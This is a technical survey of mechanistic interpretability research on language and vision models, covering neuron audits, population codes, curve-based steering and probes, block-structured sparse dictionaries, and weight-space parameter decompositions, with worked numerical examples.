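The alignment can act as a lookup table, which makes the result less surprising. Each activation identifies its input, so the table can list the value of any variable the algorithm would compute from that input. After an intervention, the table can select an activation that makes the network give the same answer as the algorithm. The alignment then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

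Sutter and colleagues showed in experiments that training can find such alignments. They used the task with Mary and John on small Pythia language models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't do the task, yet a flexible nonlinear alignment reached 100% accuracy. An alignment limited to rotations came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had been trained.

Sutter and colleagues' only test with a continuous variable was inconclusive. In a task with a yes-or-no answer, one algorithm stored a copy of the first input, a list of four continuous numbers. Accuracy stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing, for every type of alignment. They attribute this to the nonlinear alignment being too small, because other tests suggested that the activations did contain the input.

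Restricting alignments to rotations makes the method informative again, but it assumes that the network stores each variable in its own linear subspace. This assumption allows for curves, since a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate that plane. It fits poorly with Sarfati and colleagues' experiments, where the mean and standard deviation formed a surface that wasn't the sum of two separate curves.

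Researchers can also allow a nonlinear shape but specify its formula in advance, leaving only a few parameters to fit. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this with their number helix, which they checked on held-out and shuffled numbers. A network with random weights would be a useful further control, because an alignment that also succeeds there is little evidence of what training produced.

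## Surveys of neurons: how much of a language model works this way

In each of the experiments on addition, line breaking and dates, researchers started with one computation and looked for the components behind it, so the results don't show what the model's other neurons do. In autumn 2026, several researchers sampled neurons from across language models to find out how many a person can describe. They found far more than the field had expected. Cammarata recalls that three years earlier, an automated project at OpenAI had counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

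### Neurons with two signs

Most current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of their input. The first sum, the gate g, passes through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The second, u, doesn't:

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and lies between −0.28 and 0 when g is negative. If g = 3 and u = −2, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. If g = −1 and u = −2, the activation is only 0.54. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the four combinations of signs of g and u sometimes have quite different functions.

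Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons. One pole of a neuron is everything that makes its activation positive, and the other is everything that makes it negative. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things can therefore have two poles that each respond to only one.

### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

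These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around Trump. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who followed its training would count one job, but might count two or three from the finished neuron alone. Cammarata acknowledges that the number changes with the threshold for weak activations and treats it as a rough estimate.

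Independent evidence suggests that earlier measurements overstated how often neurons encode several unrelated things. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that are active for two senses of a word, such as "bank". Standard measures count all of these neurons as superposition, but most of them encode the word itself, regardless of its sense.

Tigges and colleagues tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers consist of many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for every token, the loss rose by 2.9%.

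They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave it to a judge model. Using the description, the judge could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers then removed a neuron and substituted activations that the judge had predicted for each token. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that a substitution could repair. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

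Comparison with random text is an easy test for an explanation of a neuron that handles numbers. The explanation "active on numbers near 60" would pass if the judge only had to tell passages with such numbers from passages about other things, but a computation may depend on the difference between 60 and 62. Substituting the predicted activations is a harder test because they need to be roughly the right size.

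In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", a word that its automatically generated description doesn't mention. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

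They also found that changing a single neuron rarely makes a model get a fact wrong. It usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. Recall of a fact is therefore spread over many neurons, but its parts can be interpreted. This is encouraging for the study of groups of neurons, although a fact is discrete and doesn't require the group to produce a precise value.

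Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens estimates how a vector will affect the end of the network and converts the result into scores for words. The paper describes what the J-lens finds as the concepts a model is ready to put into words, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Counting characters seems more likely to belong to the automatic processing. The J-lens might therefore produce no meaningful word for a neuron that shifts the count slightly along a curve for an attention head to read later.

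Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons with transcoder features. Many of the features were copies of single neurons, with matching input and output directions. The remaining features varied with the random starting weights and didn't match the layer's Jacobian, but they included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented. So even where neurons are readable, a list of them can miss concepts that a person would want to know about.

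### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2% comes from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers looked for the smallest share of neurons they could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose about twentyfold. The other families of dense models, in which every token passes through every neuron, showed the same pattern less strongly:

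| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone who wants to explain a prediction, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Even if all of those 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, a person couldn't read every label for one token and would need some way to group the neurons.

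The result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also looks less extreme when one counts the neurons in its shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With these included, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also be unusually easy to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* compares them with neurons in dense models by training probes that can use only a few neurons. The expert neurons responded to fewer unrelated things, and the difference grew as the router used fewer experts at a time. Some of this may come from the router, because an expert's neurons can't respond to kinds of token the router never sends them. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering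 method in place of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. However, Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar, and the 90% estimate comes from a dense model.

### An argument against superposition in neurons

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect readable neurons. Linsefors thinks a typical transformer uses something like superposition to compress features in its residual stream, but not in its neurons. The claim is about well-trained models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features anywhere.

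There is more need for superposition in the residual stream than in the neurons. In GPT-2 Small, for example, all twelve layers share the residual stream, and each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use up more than the compression saved. Another reason is that one method for splitting a network's weights finds fewer active components than there are neurons.

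Measurements in a small network support the claim about the residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. After the token "IN", the largest direct weight raises the score of "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. The weight does little harm because other parts of the network counteract it. The network therefore tolerates some interference from compression, but the study can't be used to determine how much the network's neurons could tolerate, because it replaces them with transcoder features from the start.

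*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) offers a different reason for neurons to specialise. It considers data that fall into clusters, each with its own direction that helps predict the answer. If these directions together span many dimensions, a network whose neurons specialise in single clusters can learn from fewer examples. The argument seems to fit people, places and phrases better than an angle, because an angle's two coordinates span only two dimensions however finely one divides the circle.

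Even if Linsefors is right about every MLP layer, neurons could still work in groups. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists ways a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. In one, the network stores features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with neurons. The cosine neurons that represent an angle are an example.

### Whether the tests would notice a population code

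Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at their strongest activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They also removed all the weak activations at once and saw only a small effect, which redundancy among those activations can't explain. This is good evidence that predictions on ordinary text don't depend heavily on thousands of tiny contributions.

It isn't evidence against population codes, because a population code can survive the same treatment. If a thousand neurons have evenly spaced preferred angles and activations ReLU(cos(θ − φᵢ)), keeping only the strongest 7.8% leaves the 78 neurons whose preferred angles lie within about 14 degrees of θ. They are spread almost symmetrically around θ, so their arrows still add up to an arrow in the right direction, with 31% of the original length. But if these neurons shared a layer with others that were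 much more active, the whole population could fall below the cut-off, and the angle would be lost.

The percentiles are similarly ambiguous. If every token had an angle, and the angles were evenly distributed around the circle, the top 3% of one neuron's activations would cover only angles within 5.4 degrees of its preferred one and make up about 9% of its total activation. But if only one token in fifty had an angle, and the neuron were inactive elsewhere, its entire tuning curve would lie above the 97th percentile. Focusing on strong activations is therefore more likely to miss a quantity the model tracks all the time, such as position in a line, than one it needs only occasionally, such as the sum of two numbers.

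Average loss is a poor measure of damage to computations that a model uses only occasionally. Suppose a model's loss is 2 per token, so a rise of 2.9% is 0.058, and one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If the model had predicted these answers with certainty and now gave equal probability to a hundred possible answers, its loss on those tokens would rise from 0 to ln 100, or 4.6. The average loss would rise by only 0.0046, less than a tenth of the permitted 0.058. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, removing the curve for the character count had a large effect only where the next token was a newline.

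Tigges and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happened with reasoning. They describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which occur in a gated neuron when g and u are both negative. These activations are usually weak because SiLU shrinks a negative gate so much. If the model needed them back to reason, removing them had done damage that a 2.9% rise in loss doesn't reflect.

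The choice of text matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing the neuron descriptions on unusual text, including nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. One such test would be to invent a random system with hidden states, list some observations from it and have the model predict the next one. Long lists of sums and text with a fixed line width would also be useful, since the features that count characters in Haiku became clear only on synthetic text.

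### One job, many neurons

The surveys are strong evidence that readable neurons are common in current language models. They are much weaker evidence about how groups of neurons compute, because a neuron with one describable job can still be part of a group that computes something together. For example, each curve detector in InceptionV1 would count as having one job, as would most neurons in the modular addition networks and many of the arithmetic neurons that match a simple rule.

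Gated neurons could make a population look simpler than it is. Suppose the gate opens whenever the current token is a number, and u is cos(θ − 45°), where θ is the number's angle on some circle. The positive pole responds to angles near 45° and the negative pole to angles near 225°. An audit would record two poles with one function each, although both are halves of the same wave, which is useful only in combination with other waves.

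Whether labels are enough to explain such a group depends partly on its size. Suppose the labels in the eight-neuron code for an angle are correct but crude, so that each neuron counts as 1 if the angle is within 45° of its preferred angle and as 0 otherwise. The same two neurons are then on for every angle between 0° and 45°, and their arrows always add up to one pointing at 22.5°. We can tell from the labels only which eighth of the circle contains the angle. With eight hundred neurons, the same crude labels would give the angle to within a quarter of a degree.

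Scoring neurons one at a time can't distinguish these two outcomes. Researchers could measure the difference by replacing the activations of a whole group of neurons at once with those predicted from the neurons' descriptions. The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B's addition module would be a good first test, because the correct sum is known for every prompt.

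## Methods that take a curve or a subspace as the unit

A list of labels for neurons or dictionary features doesn't show how the labelled pieces fit together. Several methods avoid this problem by describing the whole curve, or the subspace that contains it. These methods still analyze activations, and they differ mainly in whether the researcher has to choose which quantity to study beforehand.

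### Moving along a curve

When researchers know the quantity, they collect prompts in which it takes known values and average the activations at each value. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions along which these averages vary most. In that small subspace, researchers draw a smooth curve γ(t) through the averages, where t is the value. To change the value from t to t′, they replace an activation x with

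x − γ(t) + γ(t′)

This changes the position on the curve and keeps the rest of the activation, such as the context.

A steering vector is simpler. It is the difference between the averages at two values, and the experimenter adds some multiple of it to any activation. On a circle of radius 1, the vector (−1, 1) leads from the point at 0° to the point at 90°. Adding the same vector at other points has quite different effects:

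| Starting angle | New angle | Turn | New distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | +90° | 1 |
| 90° | 117° | +27° | 2.24 |
| 180° | 153° | −27° | 2.24 |
| 270° | 180° | −90° | 1 |

When activations lie on a circle of radius 1, a steering vector that moves the point at 0° to 90° has the intended effect only near the point where researchers measured it, whereas a rotation by 90 degrees works everywhere on the circle. Adding half the vector at 0° gives the correct angle, 45°, but leaves the activation only 0.71 from the centre. Halfway between opposite points, the activation is at the centre and has no angle. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the mean in Llama 3.2 1B, they avoided leaving the curve by following a spline, a smooth curve fitted through the averages.

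The result of steering also depends on which point the experimenter subtracts. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B through temperatures, ages and colours, starting from a prompt near the middle of the range. They took points on the path between neighbouring averages, measured each point's offset from the centre of the whole curve, and added that offset to the prompt's activation. On a circle, the sum still includes the prompt's own position, so starting at 0° and adding the offset for 90° gives 45°, half the intended turn. The error is small for a gently bent curve, where the middle of the range is close to the centre. The smooth changes in output are therefore evidence that these directions matter, but for hues and weekdays they are a poor test of exact positions.

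### A probe for every value

A single linear probe finds one direction along which a quantity increases. Linear field probes, which Yocum and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead use a separate direction Ψ(μ) for each value μ of the quantity. They score each value by the inner product x · Ψ(μ), where x is the activation, and predict the value with the highest score.

Sarfati and colleagues trained such probes to recognise nine means, from 300 to 700, in Llama 3.2 1B's activations. Accuracy on new activations was 87% at the first layer and 99% at the last. Probes for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. A probe that separated 300 from 350 could separate other neighbouring means only if they were close to those two, as expected if the means lie on a curve.

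Estimating one probe from its neighbours tests whether the values are in a meaningful order, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the values in between. The estimate would probably work for weekdays, because Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday on the circle, even though Llama's weekday circle seems to hold only seven labels. It wouldn't work for cats, dogs and horses, which have no such order.

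The probes' directions can form a different shape from the activations. Suppose a model stores an angle θ on an ellipse, as (2 cos θ, sin θ). The probe for angle φ, (½ cos φ, sin φ), then gives the score cos(θ − φ), which is highest when θ = φ. The activations form an ellipse wide in the first coordinate, while the probes form one wide in the second. A researcher who wants to change the stored angle should move the activation along the first ellipse, because the second only describes how to read the angle.

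### Grouping dictionary features

Researchers can look for shapes that nobody has chosen beforehand by grouping related features from an ordinary SAE. Engels and colleagues grouped GPT-2's features by direction and found circles for days, months and years. They also scored each group on how far it was from splitting into separate features, and these three were among the highest-scoring.

However, features that represent the same circle don't always point in similar directions. If twelve features tile the circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so this method would probably link them. If four features represent it, neighbours are perpendicular and non-neighbours point in opposite directions, so the method would separate them. It can therefore miss the most compact solution.

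Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped features by when they are active:

1. Run the SAE on many activations, and set sᵢ to +1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't.
2. Fit an Ising model, which physicists originally used for magnets. It gives each pattern of active features a probability proportional to exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), where the first sum runs over pairs of features.
3. Divide the features into groups with strong couplings Jᵢⱼ, ignoring their sign.
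4. Apply PCA to the activations in each group, and keep the group if a few directions contain most of the variation.

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link between features i and j once the states of all the others are known. If Jᵢⱼ is 0.5, turning on feature j multiplies the odds that feature i is active by about 7.4. If Jᵢⱼ is −0.5, turning on feature j divides those odds by the same factor. Two features that appear together only because both are common in weather reports should have little coupling if some other feature indicates a weather report.

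Step 3 ignores the signs of the couplings because features on the same curve can have negative couplings. This happens when each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, so that one is active only when the others are not. Bhalla and colleagues expect positive couplings when a compact group captures the whole shape, and a mixture of signs under dilution. But mixed signs don't always indicate dilution. The four-feature solution for a circle would also have them, since neighbouring features are often active together and opposite features never are.

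Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations built from known shapes, and it recovered all eight types of shape without using the labels. In a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary of 32,768 features, it found separate groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

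There is less evidence that the Ising model is necessary. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation both failed to separate the three concepts. But the probability that one feature is active given that another is, a much simpler measure, did about as well as the Ising couplings. The full dictionary has about 537 million pairs of features, so the simpler measure would be attractive if it also worked there. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround. Features that respond to several shapes blur the groups, and dilution, which they found in every SAE they analysed, prevents clean groups from forming.

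### Dictionaries made of blocks

Another option is to train the dictionary in groups from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the dictionary into blocks of b directions. Each block describes its part of the activation with b coordinates, which can be negative, and only the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors contribute to the reconstruction. A block counts once toward k however many of its directions it uses, which reduces the pressure during training to split a curve into pieces.

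A block of two directions can represent a whole circle, with coordinates (r cos θ, r sin θ). The length r indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the angle θ indicates its value. The axes inside the block are arbitrary because rotating them does not change the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore use PCA to choose axes for plots.

Of the three designs tested, one learns its input and output weights separately, another uses the same perpendicular directions for both, and the third shrinks every block's coordinates and drops those that reach zero. On artificial sums of known shapes, single blocks reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance of the matching shape, while the units of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructed 53%. Much of this gap probably comes from how the score is defined, because an SAE unit is one direction, and one direction can explain at most half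 the variance of an evenly covered circle, however well the SAE is trained.

A fairer comparison is the number of bits each dictionary needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. This total covers the list of active units, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself. The dictionaries differ most in the bits needed for the list. For example, specifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. With four directions per block, this selects 64 of 32,768 directions, which would take about 664 bits to specify individually.

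Fel and colleagues applied this measure to DINOv3, an image model. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, with the best results at two to four directions per block. This supports the view that directions come in groups. However, the calculation measures the SAE's description length as if every combination of its features were equally likely. A code that took into account which features tend to be active together would also shorten the SAE's description, so the result doesn't prove that the groups have to be part of training.

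With 16 directions allowed per block, the average block still seemed to use only about three. This estimate uses stable rank, which divides the total variance by the variance along the strongest direction. It therefore undercounts the dimensions of a curve with ripples, which add dimensions with less variance. For example, in the same work's analysis of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, one block stayed active for curves of every orientation, and its activations formed a closed loop. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn contained 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. Each wave takes up two dimensions, so the loop uses at least six, but its stable rank would be only about 3.4.

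Fel and colleagues conclude that the ten curve neurons and the SAE features are both fragments of this one loop. The loop better describes how the layer represents orientation, but the neurons are not an artifact of the analysis, since the activation function acts on each one separately. Any group of neurons with tuning curves narrower than a cosine would produce several waves, so finding several waves doesn't show that the network computes with them.

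### Blocks in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a similar dictionary for language models. They also prove that a penalty on total activation rewards extra directions for any concept with two or more dimensions, as in the circle example. Their dictionary adds a penalty that shrinks the directions a block doesn't need. For GPT-2 Small, they trained 4,096 blocks of six directions and compared them with three types of SAE that had the same number of directions and the same training data:

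| Measure | Best SAE | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First letters absorbed by other features | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Concept families absorbed by other features | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Score of automatic explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption occurs when a concept's main feature stays weak or inactive while other features represent the concept. Blocks reduced absorption by more than half for first letters and by almost half for concept families. However, the loss of predictive performance was about four times as large, and the blocks were harder to describe in words.

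The fourth comparison probably favours blocks because of how Dalili and Mahdavi chose the SAE features. They allowed each dictionary up to six directions to identify, for example, which weekday a text mentions. For the SAE, they chose the features that best detected weekdays in general, which are unlikely to be the ones that distinguish Monday from Tuesday.

Blocks don't always match single concepts. One block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region. The extra penalty helps only partly, because blocks matched to one-dimensional concepts in artificial data still used about four dimensions on average. In Mistral 7B, one block kept the months in order around a ring. Adding a vector from the month block raised the total probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%. This shows that the block affects whether the model names a month, but not that the angle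 around the ring determines which month it names.

### Noise, missing scales and researchers' time

Searching for shapes can turn them up by chance. If the averages for the seven weekdays landed at random angles in a plot, they would be in calendar order, clockwise or counterclockwise, once in 360 tries. A thousand such plots would contain about three weekday circles on average. For the twelve months the chance is one in 20 million, so a circle of months is much better evidence than a circle of weekdays.

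Accumulated noise can also produce smooth curves. Suppose a researcher averages activations at successive positions in one long document, and each average differs from the last by a random step in thousands of dimensions. The first principal component then explains about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, and plotting one against the other gives an almost perfect parabola. Repeating the measurement on other documents would reveal that the curve came from noise, but predicting held-out positions from the curve wouldn't, because each average is close to its neighbours.

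Curve fitting also needs a number for every example. Ages and temperatures are already numbers, but for political bias Bhalla and colleagues used text that GPT-5 had varied. Researchers can use blocks to find variation without such numbers. In DINOv3, one block tracked the lighting in rendered scenes, and another ranged from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. Researchers could check the first against the position of the artificial sun, but there is no obvious scale for checking the second. Fel and colleagues generated images for points along the way, and the images changed smoothly, but images generated between two unrelated concepts might also change smoothly.

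Even when a method finds the shape automatically, someone has to recognise the quantity and test whether the model uses it. The largest laboratories are now giving such work less priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards directly solving safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into components. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent.

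## Methods that split the weights instead of the activations

A dictionary of blocks can describe the circle that enters an MLP layer and the circle that leaves it, but not the weights that turn one into the other. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the case for studying the weights directly: if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

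A computation that involves hundreds of neurons can also be a single small component of the weights. In the cosine population code for an angle θ, neuron i has input weights (cos φᵢ, sin φᵢ). Eight hundred such neurons have 1,600 input weights, but the whole input matrix is a sum of two rank-one matrices, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. One reads cos θ and sends it to each neuron i with strength cos φᵢ, and the other reads sin θ and sends it with strength sin φᵢ. The output matrix is also a sum of two rank-one matrices.

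### Components that add up to the network

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and splits that vector into components, each with its own value for every weight. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compare the sum of all the components with the original weights, and reduce the difference.
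2. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, and use gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output.
3. Run the network again with only the most influential components, and adjust them so that the output matches the original.
4. Penalise active components that need many rank-one pieces.

The last two steps are meant to give a short description of what the network does on each input. With C components, naming an active one takes log₂ C bits, and describing each of its rank-one pieces takes another α bits. Two pieces that are always active together take 2 log₂ C + 2α bits as separate components but only log₂ C + 2α bits as one, so the pieces for cos θ and sin θ should end up in the same component.

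In a network that stored five features in two dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (cosine similarity 0.998) but were about a tenth too short. The method doesn't scale well, because each component takes as much memory as the whole network. It also recovered the right components only for a narrow range of settings.

### Removing pieces at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dealt with both problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. For each piece and each input, a small extra network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with g = 1 is therefore left intact, while a piece with g = 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. A penalty pushes every g towards zero.

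The output has to stay correct under every combination of removals, so the method cannot easily tile a curve as an SAE does. Suppose a matrix passes points on a circle through unchanged, and a decomposition splits it into twelve narrow pieces, 30 degrees apart, each reading and writing along its own direction. For a point at 0°, the piece for 0° gives the right output by itself, but if the piece for 30° also stays on, the output turns by 14 degrees and becomes 80% too long. A decomposition into two perpendicular pieces passes the test at every angle.

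Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this argument in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the removals that damage the output most. It adds a penalty on pieces that the network uses often, because a rank-one matrix can still combine unrelated computations. In some decompositions, a piece seemed to do one job for positive inputs and another for negative ones, much like the two poles of a gated neuron.

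### A language model in ten thousand pieces

They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The model has 12,288 neurons, so this is consistent with Linsefors's argument that networks have fewer active components than neurons.

| Weights used | Loss |
|---|---|
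| Original model | 2.71 |
| All the pieces | 2.72 |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, since the original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also fails under a long search for harmful removals. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable, but the decomposition is far from that point.

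The number of pieces used is more encouraging. When the number available varied from half to four times the original, the decomposition always used 6,500 to 7,000, by a stricter count, whereas transcoders used almost all the extra features they were given. A method that rejects tiles should use a stable number of pieces, but it should also reject needless splits of discrete features, so the result isn't specific to curves.

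One finding comes close to analog computation, with the coordinates of attention heads in place of neurons. In this model, attention depends on the distance τ between two tokens because the network rotates pairs of coordinates by angles proportional to τ. The interaction between a rank-one piece for the current token and one for the earlier token is therefore a sum of waves,

r₁ cos(ω₁τ + δ₁) + r₂ cos(ω₂τ + δ₂) + …

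with up to 64 waves in each of six heads. One pair of pieces, both active on more than 96% of tokens, had a strong positive interaction at short distances and a weak or negative one at longer distances. Removing the current-token piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other such pieces had little effect. No single head contained this computation, but one pair of pieces did.

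Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leave the rest in a catch-all component. For CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, this took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition. In a larger model, they found pieces that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Swapping the output directions of two pairs of pieces swapped the completions and hardly affected the model's predictions on other text. This is strong evidence for these pieces, because training hadn't optimised them for swapping.

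### One hundred functions from fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues also tested whether their method could separate functions that share neurons. They trained a network with 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at once. They called this compressed computation. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, although some components also contained part of a second function.

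The test was less demanding than it seemed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) explain in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* that the network's residual connection mixed the inputs slightly. Bhagat and colleagues had shown that the network needed this mixing to do better than it would by ignoring half the functions. Without the residual connection, a network trained on squared error learned 50 functions and ignored the others.

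Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error, with ReLU(x) as the target. This penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. Twenty errors of 0.3 add 1.8 to the loss when squared but only 0.16 when raised to the fourth power, while a single error of 1 adds 1 either way. The network now computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about one twenty-eighth of what it would have been if it had ignored half of them.

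Each input activates a set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, with weights of about 0.34, and has weights of about −0.02 to the other neurons. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights approximately reverse the input weights. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's codeword of the same length, the strongest output was always the second input's. A description with the codewords and three numbers had a loss only 13% above the trained network's.

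All the neurons in a codeword respond to their input in nearly the same way, roughly as ReLU(0.34x), and any one of them could supply the right function. The network needs several only to distinguish that input from others that share the neurons. This looks like analog computation because the network adds several graded contributions to get each continuous output, but it differs from approximating x² with ramps. Those ramps need different thresholds because no single ramp has the right shape.

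### A yes-or-no task that uses every neuron

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer to compute whether both inputs in each possible pair were on. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs. The standard network had 1,000 neurons, and exactly three inputs were on at a time.

Every neuron contributed to every output. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, apparently at random. Representative values are 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any given pair, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to the signs of their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their activations are:

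| Inputs on | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the columns for matching signs, subtracting the two mixed columns and multiplying by 4 gives 0 in the first three rows and 1 in the last. Other combinations of the same columns would give all the other yes-or-no functions of the two inputs.

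Other active inputs shift each neuron's activation, but averaging over many neurons mostly cancels the shifts. With these weights, 1,000 neurons and three active inputs, a rough calculation gives a typical error of 0.12 when neither input of the pair is on and 0.06 when one is. When both are on, the output averages 1.05 and varies by about 0.03. Using four times as many neurons would halve the random errors.

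Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) had constructed a network for the same task by hand in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. As Newgas describes it, each neuron is connected to only a few inputs. With m inputs and d neurons, each weight is 1 with probability (log m)²/√d and 0 otherwise. The output for a pair is the average of the neurons connected to both inputs. For a given m, there are about (log m)⁴ of these neurons regardless of d, so a larger network improves the average only by making interference rarer.

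In the dense network, a fixed share of all neurons falls into each group. Newgas estimates that its squared error scales as s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs, while the sparse construction's scales as s/(√d (log m)²). By this estimate, the dense network is more accurate when the layer is wide and few inputs are active. The estimate relies on several approximations. At Newgas's standard sizes, the formula for the "sparse" network also gives each weight a probability of about two thirds of being nonzero, so the contrast applies only to much larger networks. But the trained networks learned the dense solution even when they had enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own.

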